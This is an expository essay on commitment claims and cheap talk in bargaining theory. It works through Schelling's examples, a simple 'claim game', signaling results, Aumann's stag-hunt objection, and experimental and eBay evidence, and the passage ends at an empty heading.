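# Costless claims of irrevocable commitment and why rational counterparts discount them

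## What a commitment claim is, and the game used to test one

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that makes backing down impossible or very costly. A commitment claim is a statement such as "I cannot back down" or "my board will not let me go higher". Negotiators often make such claims when bargaining over wages, house prices and tariffs. A negotiator who truly cannot retreat has an advantage over one who can, so every negotiator would like the other side to think that she cannot, and saying so costs nothing. The listener knows this and has to decide how much to believe the claim, a puzzle that economists have worked on since the 1950s.

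The discussion starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which looked at disputes in which any of a range of deals would leave both sides better off than no deal. Within that range, there is no natural stopping point because each side would take less rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. One side finally concedes because it thinks the other will not. Schelling concluded, paradoxically, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If a negotiator remains free to give in, her opponent can wait for her to do so.

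His best-known illustration is a wage negotiation. A union wants $2 an hour and expects the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, the union's officials stir up their members by persuading them that the employer can afford $2, and even that any negotiator who fails to get close to $2 must be incompetent. The officials then cannot accept less, because they have lost control of the members or would lose their posts if they tried. The employer now faces a strike that the officials have given up the power to prevent.

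In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir, Schelling recalled getting the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it used continually. His essay on the idea became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) credits that book with turning game theorists towards the timing of moves and what each player knows when moving. Economists have since built formal bargaining models on Schelling's tactic. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), which presents one such model, opens with the union passage.

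### Bound, claiming to be bound, and believed

The union's officials needed to lose the ability to settle for less, let the employer know it, and have the employer believe it. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Schelling's example of a house sale shows all three together. A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but insisting on that figure will not persuade the seller. So he makes a recorded, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000 to him, so he would rather walk away. He can then show the seller the contract and truthfully say that he won't pay more.

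If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer is worse off than before he made it. The seller holds out for $19,000, expecting him to give in as an ordinary buyer would, but he can't. Schelling calls such a device a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. If there is no bet but the seller believes there is one, the buyer gets the house for $16,000 and could still have paid more if the seller had refused. This is the most comfortable position for a negotiator because she gets the effect of a commitment without the danger, which is why there is reason to be suspicious of anyone who merely reports one.

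Definitions of commitment can blur these distinctions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about its future power, defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something, and a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise ties credibility to whether other actors believe the committing party will follow through. On these definitions, a successful bluff is a credible commitment. Schelling uses the word for the restriction itself, which allows us to ask whether any restriction backs a pledge that people believe.

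Real restrictions also vary in strength. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, in which case the third party would collect nothing. Schelling thought that often neither side knows exactly how strong a commitment is. It still helps to start with two clear-cut kinds of speaker, a bound speaker who cannot back down and a free speaker who still can, whatever she says.

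### Cheap talk, beliefs and equilibrium

The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), in their survey *Cheap Talk*, define cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect the listener's beliefs. For a commitment claim such as "I cannot back down", this means that the speaker gives up nothing by saying it, that saying it does not itself bind the speaker, and that the listener cannot check whether it is true.

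A purely verbal declaration can still commit the speaker. Schelling imagined a buyer who names his limit so firmly, and before such an audience, that paying more would ruin his standing as a bargainer. If the seller knows this and any breach would certainly be discovered, the declaration is itself the commitment. Cheap talk covers the remaining cases, where the speaker can make the claim and then back down without penalty. Farrell and Rabin stress that such talk doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs, but people act on what they hear, and their actions can change payoffs a good deal.

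The listener's prior, written p, is the probability he gives to the speaker's being bound before she speaks, based on what he knows about people in her position. His posterior is the probability he gives after hearing her. Suppose that 30 speakers in 100 are bound, that all 30 say so, and that 35 of the 70 free speakers say so too. A listener who hears the claim is then facing one of 65 people, of whom 30 are bound, so his posterior is 30/65, or about 46 percent, up from a prior of 30 percent. The size of the shift depends on how many free speakers send the same message. There is no shift under pooling (every speaker sends it) or babbling (speakers' words have no connection with the facts and listeners ignore them).

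The last term is equilibrium. Myerson describes a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion in game theory, as a prediction of all the players' behaviour in which each does the best he can for himself, given what the others are predicted to do. The concept matters because no other prediction could be common knowledge among rational players, since at least one player who believed it would do something else. When some players know things that others do not, theorists also require that beliefs follow from the predicted behaviour, as 46 percent followed from the figures above. An equilibrium in this sense need not be likely. A game can have several, and Farrell and Rabin warn that some of them are absurd as forecasts of what people will do.

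### The claim game

A small game makes the listener's problem exact. It may be called the claim game, and it runs as follows.

1. The speaker is bound with probability p and otherwise free. She knows which she is. The listener knows only p.
2. She says "I cannot back down" or stays silent. Neither costs her anything.
3. The listener concedes or resists.
4. If he resists, a free speaker backs down. A bound speaker cannot, and the two collide.

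The payoffs, with the speaker's first, are these:

| | Listener concedes | Listener resists |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is bound | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Speaker is free | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |

A free speaker who meets resistance gets 1 by backing down and 0 by holding out, so she backs down. Each player would rather give way than collide, but would much rather the other gave way. Schelling's simplest bargaining diagram has the same structure, with two possible agreements, each favouring a different side, and nothing for either if both insist.

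Let q be the listener's posterior probability, when he has to choose, that the speaker is bound. Conceding gives him 1 for certain. Resisting gives him 5 if she is free and 0 if she is bound, for an expected payoff of 5 × (1 − q). Conceding is at least as good when 1 ≥ 5 × (1 − q), that is, when q ≥ 0.8. A listener who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is bound expects 2.5 from resisting and should resist. One who is 90 percent sure expects only 0.5 and should concede. So a claim changes a rational listener's choice only if it moves his belief across 80 percent. A claim that raises it from 30 to 46 percent gives him information but doesn't benefit the speaker, because he still resists.

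This rule has a forerunner in Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he gave in 1959. It set up a game in which a victim resists or complies, and a threatener then punishes or lets the matter drop. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too, so threats are implausible on their face, and Ellsberg's first remedy was for the threatener to bind himself irrevocably. Bill Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* works through the victim's side. Suppose complying does the victim 20 units of damage, while resisting does none if the threat is empty and 100 if it is carried out. The victim should then comply once the chance of punishment passes one in five, a threshold Ellsberg called the critical risk.

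The same calculation gives the 0.8. Measured from his best outcome, the listener loses 4 by conceding and 5 in a collision, and the critical risk is the first loss divided by the second. The threshold is high because conceding is nearly as bad for him as colliding. If a collision left him at −20 instead of 0, the critical risk would drop to 4/25, or 0.16, and he would do well to concede even to a speaker who was probably bluffing. Ellsberg began his lecture with a real case of this kind. In late 1958 an elderly woman passed a New York bank teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid, which she would throw at him, and that she had two men in the bank. The teller handed over $3,420. He did not need to think the note was probably true, because losing the bank's money was a small loss to him compared with acid in the face. A costless claim may therefore succeed because of what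 the listener stands to lose, and how far he believes it may matter little.

### If the listener could see the commitment

The natural benchmark is a version of the game in which the listener observes whether the speaker is bound. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the stock example of two drivers on a collision course. One tears out the steering wheel and conspicuously throws it from the car, so the other has to swerve.

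When the listener in the claim game can see whether the speaker is bound, he concedes to a bound speaker, who gets 5, and resists a free one, who gets 1. Being visibly bound rather than visibly free therefore gains the speaker 4. The listener also benefits from seeing. Suppose the probability p that the speaker is bound is 0.3. A listener who can see gets 1 from bound speakers and 5 from free ones, an average of 3.8. A listener who learns nothing resists everyone, since 0.3 is below the 0.8 threshold for conceding, and averages 3.5 because he gets 0 from the 30% of speakers who are bound. Those speakers also get 0, instead of the 5 they would have got if he could see. Visibility hurts only free speakers who face a listener with a prior of 0.8 or more, because he would have conceded if he couldn't see that they were free.

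In the game, chance determines whether the speaker is committed, and the listener never is. Schelling also considered people who can choose to commit themselves. He imagined a culture in which everyone accepts "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever first makes an offer with those words wins the bargain. If the two sides bargain by letter, both may make binding offers before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling remarked that outside such a culture there is no simple, universal way to commit oneself, and that most of the available ways are ambiguous or unsure. A government whose legislature has fixed its position by law, and will not reconvene in time to change it, comes close to having a commitment that the other side can see, whereas a stranger who says that her hands are tied offers only her word.

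### "I will not" and "I cannot"

A negotiator who says "I will not back down" is stating a plan, while one who says "I cannot back down" is making a factual claim about themselves. People use the two phrases almost interchangeably when bargaining, but a listener has different reasons to doubt each one.

Schelling's house buyer can make the first kind of statement even to a seller who knows he would pay twenty. The buyer says he is firmly resolved not to go above sixteen. If the seller gives in, Schelling asked, did the buyer fool him or convince him of the truth? The buyer himself may not have known what he would have done next. A plan is not yet true or false when the speaker announces it, and the listener's reaction can affect whether she carries it out. Myerson makes the general point that such threats are valuable because they influence the other side's choice, so once the other side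 has chosen, there is no general reason to want to carry them out. In the claim game, a free speaker who says "I will not" and meets resistance does better to break her word.

"I cannot" avoids that difficulty, because a bound speaker has no later choice to reconsider. The claim is true or false before she makes it, and the listener's belief doesn't change that. He has to ask whether a speaker who was not bound would say it too. Farrell and Rabin draw the same line between talk about private information and talk about intentions. For intentions only, they also ask whether the speaker would have reason to do what she said if the listener believed her. *Demonstrating Restraint* divides its policy options similarly. A state can try to show its rivals that it would not want to overpower them, or it can arrange matters so that it would have no incentive to, or would be unable to.

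Penalties connect the two kinds of statement. The union's officials were physically able to sign for $1.60, but they "could not" because they would have lost their jobs. In the claim game, a free speaker gains 1 by backing down after the listener resists and 0 by holding out. If backing down also carries a penalty of more than 1, she will hold out, so for the listener's purposes she is a bound speaker.

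## When a costless claim can and cannot move a rational listener

In the claim game, the listener concedes only if he is at least 80 percent sure that the speaker is bound. If his prior is lower than that, no costless message can raise his belief far enough, because bound and free speakers both want him to concede.

To see why, let c be the chance that the listener concedes after a particular message. A bound speaker gets 5 if he concedes and 0 if he resists, so she expects 5c. A free speaker gets 5 or 1, so she expects 1 + 4c. Both amounts rise with c, so if "I cannot back down" brought a higher chance of concession than silence, every speaker would say it. The listener would then learn nothing from it, his posterior would equal his prior p, and with p below 0.8 he would resist. The claim would therefore bring no chance of concession, which contradicts the assumption that it brought a higher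 one than silence. By the same argument, silence can't bring a higher chance of concession than the claim.

So the claim and silence must bring the same chance of concession. If speakers use both messages, the listener's two posteriors average to p. When p is below 0.8, at least one posterior is too, and he resists for certain after that message, so the chance of concession is zero after both. In every equilibrium with p below 0.8, then, the listener resists, free speakers back down, and a collision follows with probability p.

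*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general result that if every type of speaker ranks the listener's possible responses in the same order, and none is indifferent, the listener makes only one response in equilibrium. For example, all job applicants prefer a higher wage, so an employer who has only their word pays them all the same. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) proves a version for two hostile groups, in which some speakers always fight and others would prefer peace if they felt safe. Both kinds want the other side to hold back, so a costless assurance of peaceful intentions is no more effective than a costless threat.

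A costless claim may still carry some information. In the earlier example, only half of the free speakers made the claim, so it raised the listener's belief to 46 percent. That pattern is an equilibrium because the listener resists whatever he hears, so no speaker cares which message she sends. *Persuading part of an audience* (2019) reserves the term "effective information transmission" for talk that leaves the speaker better off than if the listener had acted on his prior. Talk in the claim game can be informative but not effective. In games with more than two responses, a listener may answer different messages with different responses that the speaker likes equally well. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that some equilibria of this kind disappear once the speaker's preferences depend even slightly on the truth.

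If p is above 0.8, the listener concedes anyway, and the claim does not change his belief, but speakers may still have to make it. Suppose everyone makes the claim and the listener would take silence as a sign that the speaker is free. He would resist a silent speaker, so nobody stays silent, and his suspicion is never tested. A bound speaker who omitted the claim would lose 5, and a free one would lose 4. In another equilibrium, the listener ignores the claim and concedes to everyone, silent or not.

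### What disbelief costs

The listener is right to resist when p is below 0.8, but he also loses by it, because he ignores true claims along with false ones. In every collision, the two players lose the joint payoff of 6 they would have received if he could see who was bound. The average loss is 6p, and bound speakers, who told the truth, bear five-sixths of it.

The loss is greatest just below the threshold. At p = 0.79 the listener expects 1.05 from resisting and 1 from conceding, so he resists. Nearly four meetings in five then end in a collision, and the two players together average 1.26 instead of the 6 they would get if he conceded. At p = 0.81 he concedes to everyone and there are no collisions.

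Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, call this problem Cassandra's curse, after the prophetess whom Apollo condemned to be disbelieved. In their example, a seller offers a single item that the buyer values at $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5, 30 and 65 percent. The item costs the seller $40 with probability 40 percent and nothing otherwise, and only she knows which. Without any talk, her best price is $50 at either cost.

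The buyer now proposes a code. He will say "A" if his value is $100 or $10, and "B" if it is $50. If he keeps to it, the seller does best to charge $50 after "B". After "A", she does best to charge $100 if the item cost her $40 and $10 if it cost her nothing. Her average profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60, and the buyer's average gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer who values the item at $50 gains nothing by saying "B", since he then pays his full value. If he says "A", he has a 60 percent chance of getting it for $10, for an average gain of $24. So the buyer will say "A" whatever his value, and the seller, who can work this out, keeps her price at $50.

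Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that when one seller offers one good to one buyer, any amount of talk before the seller posts a price leaves both sides with payoffs they could have had without it. They also show that talk can help when there are several goods, several units of one good, or repeated sales, so the first result covers a narrower case than most real negotiations.

### When interests partly agree

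A speaker can convey more if she doesn't want the listener to go to extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who knows a quantity and a listener who has to act on it. Sobel illustrates this with spending on a public project. An official knows how much the project needs, a number t equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The minister, who sets the budget, wants to spend exactly t. The official wants the minister to spend t + b, where b is a small positive bias. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the budget and their own ideal.

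Exact reports cannot work here. If the minister believed the official's figure, the official would add b to it, and if he learned to subtract some amount, she would add that amount too. Reports can work if they name only broad ranges, because the official then has no way to exaggerate by a little.

Suppose she reports only which of several intervals contains t, and the minister then budgets the midpoint of that interval. An official whose t lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, or officials near the boundary would misreport. Her ideal, b above the boundary, therefore has to lie halfway between those midpoints. This happens when the upper interval is longer than the lower one by 4b. If the lowest interval has length x, then N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when

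Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since x must be positive, the greatest number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

If the official's bias b is 0.05, her report can distinguish at most three intervals, because 2N(N − 1)b must be below 1, and it equals 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4. The lowest interval has length 0.133 and each of the others is 0.2 longer than the one before, so the cuts are at 0.133 and 0.467. The minister budgets the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. An official who knows that the project needs 0.4 would like 0.45. The closest available budget is 0.3, so she truthfully reports the middle interval. The minister's average squared error falls from 0.083 with no report to 0.016. Smaller biases allow finer reports, with seven messages at b = 0.01, while at b = 0.25 or more the official can convey nothing.

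Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

Commitment claims don't convey even this partial information because the speaker's bias has no limit. An official who needs a budget of 0.4 doesn't want a budget of 1, but a speaker in the claim game, whether bound or free, wants the listener to be as sure as possible that she is bound. Even if speakers could choose between "it would be hard for me to back down", "very hard" and "impossible", they would all say "impossible", because no speaker loses anything when the listener overestimates her commitment.

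### A listener who can walk away

A strong claim can start to hurt the speaker once the listener has somewhere else to go. Suppose he can leave the negotiation instead of conceding or resisting, which gives the speaker 0.5 and himself 2. The payoffs, with the speaker's first, are now these:

| | Listener concedes | Listener resists | Listener walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker is bound | 5, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 2 |
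| Speaker is free | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 0.5, 2 |

Consider an equilibrium in which bound speakers say "I cannot back down" and free speakers stay silent. A listener who hears the claim knows that the speaker is bound, and his best response is to walk away, which gives him 2. If he hears nothing, he knows that she is free, so he resists and gets 5. A free speaker gets 1 by staying silent and would get 0.5 by making the claim. A bound speaker gets 0.5 by making the claim and would get 0 by staying silent, because the listener would resist and the two would collide. Neither type wants to switch, so the listener can believe the claim, although any speaker can still make it freely and he still cannot check it.

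When p is 0.3, the listener averages 4.1 in this equilibrium, compared with 3.5 if he resisted everyone, and there are no collisions. He never concedes, because walking away is worth 2 to him and conceding only 1. The bound speaker therefore doesn't get the concession she wanted, but she still gains because her claim brings an early end to a negotiation that would otherwise have gone badly.

The listener can believe the claim here because he prefers leaving to conceding, a free speaker would rather back down than lose him, and a bound speaker would rather lose him than collide. If leaving were worth only 0.7 to the listener, he would concede to a speaker he knew to be bound. The claim could then win the speaker 5, so every free speaker would make it and the pooling result would return. In this game, then, the listener can believe the claim only if believing it does not make him concede.

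A house seller who says she can't go below her asking price faces a similar risk, because a buyer who believes her may look at other houses. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, gave an early model of talk that affects bargaining. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, place it among models in which bargainers use talk to trade off price against the chance of a deal. Sellers who would accept a low price are willing to say so because it makes a sale more likely.

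### Round prices on eBay

Backus, Blake and Tadelis start from a seller who announces "forty-two dollars and not a penny less". If the announcement worked, sellers willing to take less would make it too, and buyers would learn to ignore it. They argue that to explain how anyone can credibly signal strength, one must first explain why anyone would willingly signal weakness. Rug stores that are forever "going out of business", for example, signal weakness to attract customers.

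They looked for this trade-off in eBay's Best Offer feature, where a seller posts an asking price and buyers can propose a lower one. Their data cover 10.5 million listings of collectibles from June 2012 to May 2013, with asking prices between $50 and $550. They suspected that a round price such as $200 signals a willingness to deal and that a precise one nearby signals firmness, though choosing one over the other costs practically nothing. In the version published in 2019, they report that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Sellers who used round prices were also more likely to accept a similar offer, so the signal reflected a real difference between sellers.

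Backus, Blake and Tadelis tested whether round-priced items were worse in ways that buyers could see and the researchers couldn't. They used listings from eBay's British site that also appeared on the American one. American buyers saw the same photographs and description as British buyers, but with the price converted into dollars, so an item at £100 no longer looked round. At £100, the roundness itself lowered British offers by about £2.20 compared with American ones. Hidden differences in quality are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

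The study is good evidence that costless signals can work when sellers have something to lose by seeming too firm, but weaker evidence about commitment claims. A precise price only hints that a seller is firm, and the researchers leave open whether firm sellers are more patient, have better alternatives or mind haggling less. A seller could be firm for any of these reasons and still be able to accept less.

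In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users, but not mobile users, send a written message with each offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, estimate that this cut the rate of failed negotiations by 14 percent among users who wrote messages because of the change. People started using the feature immediately, but the benefit came later. This reduction is evidence against the idea that bargainers ignore costless messages altogether, although the estimate covers messages of every kind, not only claims of commitment.

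### Should a listener treat talk as noise?

The walk-away game also has an equilibrium in which the claim means nothing. If the listener ignores all messages, speakers have no reason to match their words to the facts, and if their words don't match the facts, he is right to ignore them. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium like this one. One could conclude that it is the natural outcome, and that listeners should presume costless claims are noise until something shows otherwise.

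Farrell and Rabin reject this conclusion. In their example, an employer is hiring Sally for a demanding or an undemanding job and thinks it equally likely that her ability is high or low. Sally and the employer both do better if she gets the job that suits her. The obvious outcome is that she tells the truth and the employer believes her. She could use any two words for high and low ability, as long as the employer understood them. But it is also an equilibrium for the employer to disregard whatever she says and always give her the undemanding job. If she has high ability, both of them then get nothing, even though she had no reason to mislead the employer.

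Farrell and Rabin consider this second equilibrium absurd because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a message, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Under this view, called the rich-language assumption, a message may fail because listeners don't believe it, but it should not fail because they don't understand it.

The assumption leads to different predictions in the two versions of the claim game. In the original version, the listener understands "I cannot back down" but ignores it, because the speaker would want him to believe it whether or not it was true. Babbling is therefore a reasonable prediction. In the walk-away version, with p at 0.3, a listener who ignores the claim resists every speaker, which gives bound speakers 0 and free speakers 1. If he believed the claim, he would leave, and either kind of speaker would get 0.5. Only a bound speaker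 gains from being believed, so the listener has good reason to take the claim at face value.

If p were 0.7 instead, a listener who learned nothing would walk away from every speaker, since leaving gives him 2 and resisting only 1.5. The credible message would then be the opposite one, "I can back down", which is the same kind of admission the rug stores make. A free speaker who persuaded him of it would get 1 instead of 0.5, while a bound speaker who did so would end in a collision.

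People won't necessarily reveal as much as their incentives permit. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing and wants the employer to hire her as a well-paid manager who chooses the task herself. In one equilibrium she reveals the worthwhile task before she is hired, but this holds only if the employer interprets every possible remark, including "I won't tell you", as naming one task or the other. That equilibrium is as implausible as babbling was in the first example, because Sally and the employer share a language and she can make her refusal understood.

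Farrell turned the intuition into a formal test. An equilibrium fails if some group of speakers could announce "I am one of this group" and exactly the members of that group would gain from being believed. Babbling in the walk-away game fails the test, for the reasons just given, while babbling in the original claim game passes it. But Sobel thinks the economist Matthew Rabin argued convincingly against the test, and points out that it often rules out every equilibrium a game has. This happens in the game between the minister and the official when b is 0.05. In the three-message equilibrium, the most informative one available, every official whose project needs more than about 0.756 would gain by announcing that fact, and no other official would. That equilibrium therefore fails, and so do the equilibria with one and two messages.

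## Aumann's objection and the self-signaling test

A speaker who says "I will stand firm" while both sides are deciding can still do something else, so the listener has to consider what she will want to do once she thinks he believes her.

Farrell and Rabin begin with an easy case. Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the station, and nothing or less if they miss each other. As they get into separate cars, Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Would she want Roberto to believe this if it were true? Might she also want him to believe it if it were false? And if she thought he believed it, would she have a reason to go there?

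The answers are yes, no and yes, so Roberto can safely drive to Eatery 2. The first two questions test whether the message is what Farrell and Rabin call self-signaling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. The last question tests whether it is self-committing, meaning that the speaker would have a reason to carry it out once the listener believed it.

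Some messages fail both tests. Suppose Susan and Roberto share a business in which each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan says she will work hard. She does better by slacking whatever Roberto does, so she has no reason to keep her word even if he believes her. She would also like him to work hard whatever she plans to do. Farrell and Rabin conclude that a credible message must at least be self-committing.

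### The stag hunt

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that this is not enough. His example, from *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), is a version of the stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin tell as a story about two hunters. Artemis and Calliope each decide one morning whether to hunt stag or rabbits. They can catch a stag only together, and a hunter who goes after rabbits does slightly better without competition. Artemis's payoff comes first:

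| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says, "I will hunt stag." If Calliope believes her, Calliope will hunt stag too, and Artemis then gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But it is not self-signaling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to believe her. She gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope also hunts rabbits.

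Aumann inferred that Artemis's promise to hunt stag conveys nothing. Artemis would make it whatever she meant to do, so Calliope learns only that Artemis would like her to hunt stag, which Calliope already knew. Even if both hunters make this promise, neither learns anything about what the other will do.

Calliope also has a lot to lose by trusting a false promise. If s is the chance that Artemis hunts stag, Calliope expects 9s from hunting stag and 7 + s from hunting rabbits, so she should join the hunt only if s is at least 7/8. The same calculation applies to Artemis, who has to guess whether Calliope will believe her. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, describe a speaker who expects the listener to ignore her but thinks there is some chance that he won't. She makes the promise in case it works, then plays safe. In the stag hunt, Artemis does the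 same if she is less than 7/8 sure that Calliope will believe her. So whether the hunters have reason to keep or break their promises depends on whether they expect promises to work.

### Getting one's way

Both hunters prefer the same outcome, but people who announce that they will stand firm usually want different ones. The simplest game of this kind is the battle of the sexes, in which Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together but Pat prefers the opera and Chris a prize fight. Pat's payoff comes first:

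| | Chris goes to the opera | Chris goes to the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Pat goes to the opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Pat goes to the fight | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Pat says, "I'm going to the opera." If Chris believes it, Chris will go too, and Pat will want to be there, so the message is self-committing. If Pat were going to the fight, Pat would want Chris there too and would gain nothing by sending Chris to the opera. The message is therefore also self-signaling, and Pat can get the better evening by announcing it.

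This works if only one of them speaks. If each announces a favourite, the two credible messages cancel out. Farrell and Rabin compare the result to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way. Rabin proved in 1994 that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least the payoff from the other's favourite equilibrium, here 1, in any plausible outcome, because either player can give up and let the other choose.

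In chicken, the game of two drivers on a collision course, each player can yield or stand firm, and both choose at the same time. The payoffs here match those of the claim game, with 3 each if both yield:

| | Listener yields | Listener stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Speaker stands firm | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the listener believes "I will stand firm", he yields, because yielding gives him 1 and standing firm gives him 0. The speaker then gets 5 by standing firm and 3 by yielding, so the message is self-committing. But a speaker who privately plans to yield also wants him to believe the message, because she gets 3 if he yields and 1 if he stands firm. The message is therefore not self-signaling. No speaker would want to announce "I will yield", because a listener who believed it would stand firm, which hurts her whatever she does.

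The two games differ in what happens when both players give way. If each player's payoff in that case is m and the other payoffs are those in the chicken table, "I will stand firm" is self-committing when m is below 5. It is self-signaling only when m is below 1, because only then does a speaker who plans to yield prefer the listener to stand firm. Pat and Chris do worst if each defers to the other, since they end up in different places. Two bargainers who both soften usually meet somewhere in between, which each prefers to giving in completely, so most haggling over a price or a wage is closer to chicken.

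A believable announcement would be very valuable in chicken. Without one, the game has an equilibrium in which each player stands firm with probability 2/3. They then collide four times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 1.67. A speaker whose announcement worked would get 5. If Aumann is right, announcements of firmness fail where a negotiator would most like to use them, in disputes where both sides can still back down and each hopes the other will.

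### Does failing the test make a message worthless?

Farrell and Rabin accepted that Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. They gave the example of a firm proposing to its rival that both cut output to raise prices, and that each return to full production if the other cheats. If both firms care enough about future profits, the plan is self-committing, but it is not self-signaling, because a firm that intends to cheat also wants its rival to cut output. Competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations between rivals, and Farrell and Rabin thought that experiments and common sense generally supported the law.

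Farrell suggested in 1988 that the answer depends on the order of events. If a player has already chosen her move when she picks her message, Aumann's criticism is compelling. If she picks the message first and expects the listener to believe it, she has a reason to make it true.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both claims with 252 people, mostly students, at a university in Barcelona. In the main treatment, they played ten rounds of a stag hunt for money, with partners drawn at random each round from groups of six. Each player got 90 pesetas if both hunted stag and 70 if neither did. If only one did, that player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the one who played safe got 80. In each pair, one player marked an intended move on a slip, and the partner read it before both chose.

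Pairs reached the stag outcome in 16 percent of rounds without slips and 86 percent of rounds with them. Senders announced the stag 95 percent of the time, and both players then hunted it on 282 of those 315 occasions. The results were almost the same in all three versions, although the risk of trusting a liar differed a good deal between them. Believing the message was the more profitable choice if the sender was at least 67 to 88 percent likely to keep their word, depending on the version, and senders did so 94 percent of the time.

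One explanation might be that people felt bound by what they had written. Charness tested this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as Susan and Roberto's business. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds but did so in only 7 of those 71, so they were willing to mislead a partner in writing when it earned them more.

Charness then reversed the order, so that senders in six groups recorded their move before writing the message, and their partners knew it. Senders still claimed to have chosen the stag 82 percent of the time, but only 57 percent of those claims were true. Pairs reached the stag outcome in 38 percent of rounds. At that rate of honesty, a partner who trusted the message and chose the stag would expect about 56 pesetas, compared with about 76 from playing safe. Two groups hunted stag almost every time, two almost never did, and two remained mixed.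 When Charness counted each group as a single observation, this treatment differed significantly from the one in which messages came first, but not from the one without messages. With only six groups, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Broken agreements in Manchester

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, found much less trust. In eight sessions at the University of Manchester, 160 people played ten rounds on computers, each against a different opponent. Two players who both hunted stag earned 1,000 points each, and a lone stag hunter earned nothing. In one game, playing safe earned 800 points whatever the opponent did, so a player who planned to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. In the other, it earned 700 if both played safe and 900 if the opponent hunted stag, so a player who planned to play safe had a reason to persuade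 the opponent to hunt stag, as in Aumann's example.

In half the sessions, both players simultaneously announced their intentions before playing. Without announcements, players behaved similarly in the two games and mostly settled on the safe choice. Players who made announcements usually announced the stag in both games. When the safe payoff was fixed, pairs agreed on the stag 148 times and both players kept the agreement 137 times, or 93 percent. When a player could gain by lying, pairs agreed 130 times and both kept the agreement only 32 times, or 25 percent. Announcing the stag and then playing safe was the most profitable course in that second game, as Aumann's argument implies.

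Even there, announcements raised the share of rounds in which both players hunted stag from 5.5 to 18.5 percent. In two further sessions, Clark and colleagues changed the payoffs so that players wanted their opponents to know their true plans, whatever those were. When a pair agreed on the stag, both players hunted it 18 times out of 25. But only about half of all announcements named the stag, even though that message now passed both tests, and most players settled for the safe outcome.

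Charness tried the second Manchester game in Barcelona, again with a single written message. All 120 messages announced the stag, and both players hunted it in 101 rounds, or 84 percent. So the payoffs alone can't explain the broken agreements in Manchester. The difference may come from the two-way announcements, the use of computers instead of handwritten slips, or what the two sets of students expected of each other. Charness did not claim to know which. The last possibility fits the payoffs of the stag hunt, which give players reason to keep a promise only if they expect others to rely on it.

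### Talking before choosing, and after

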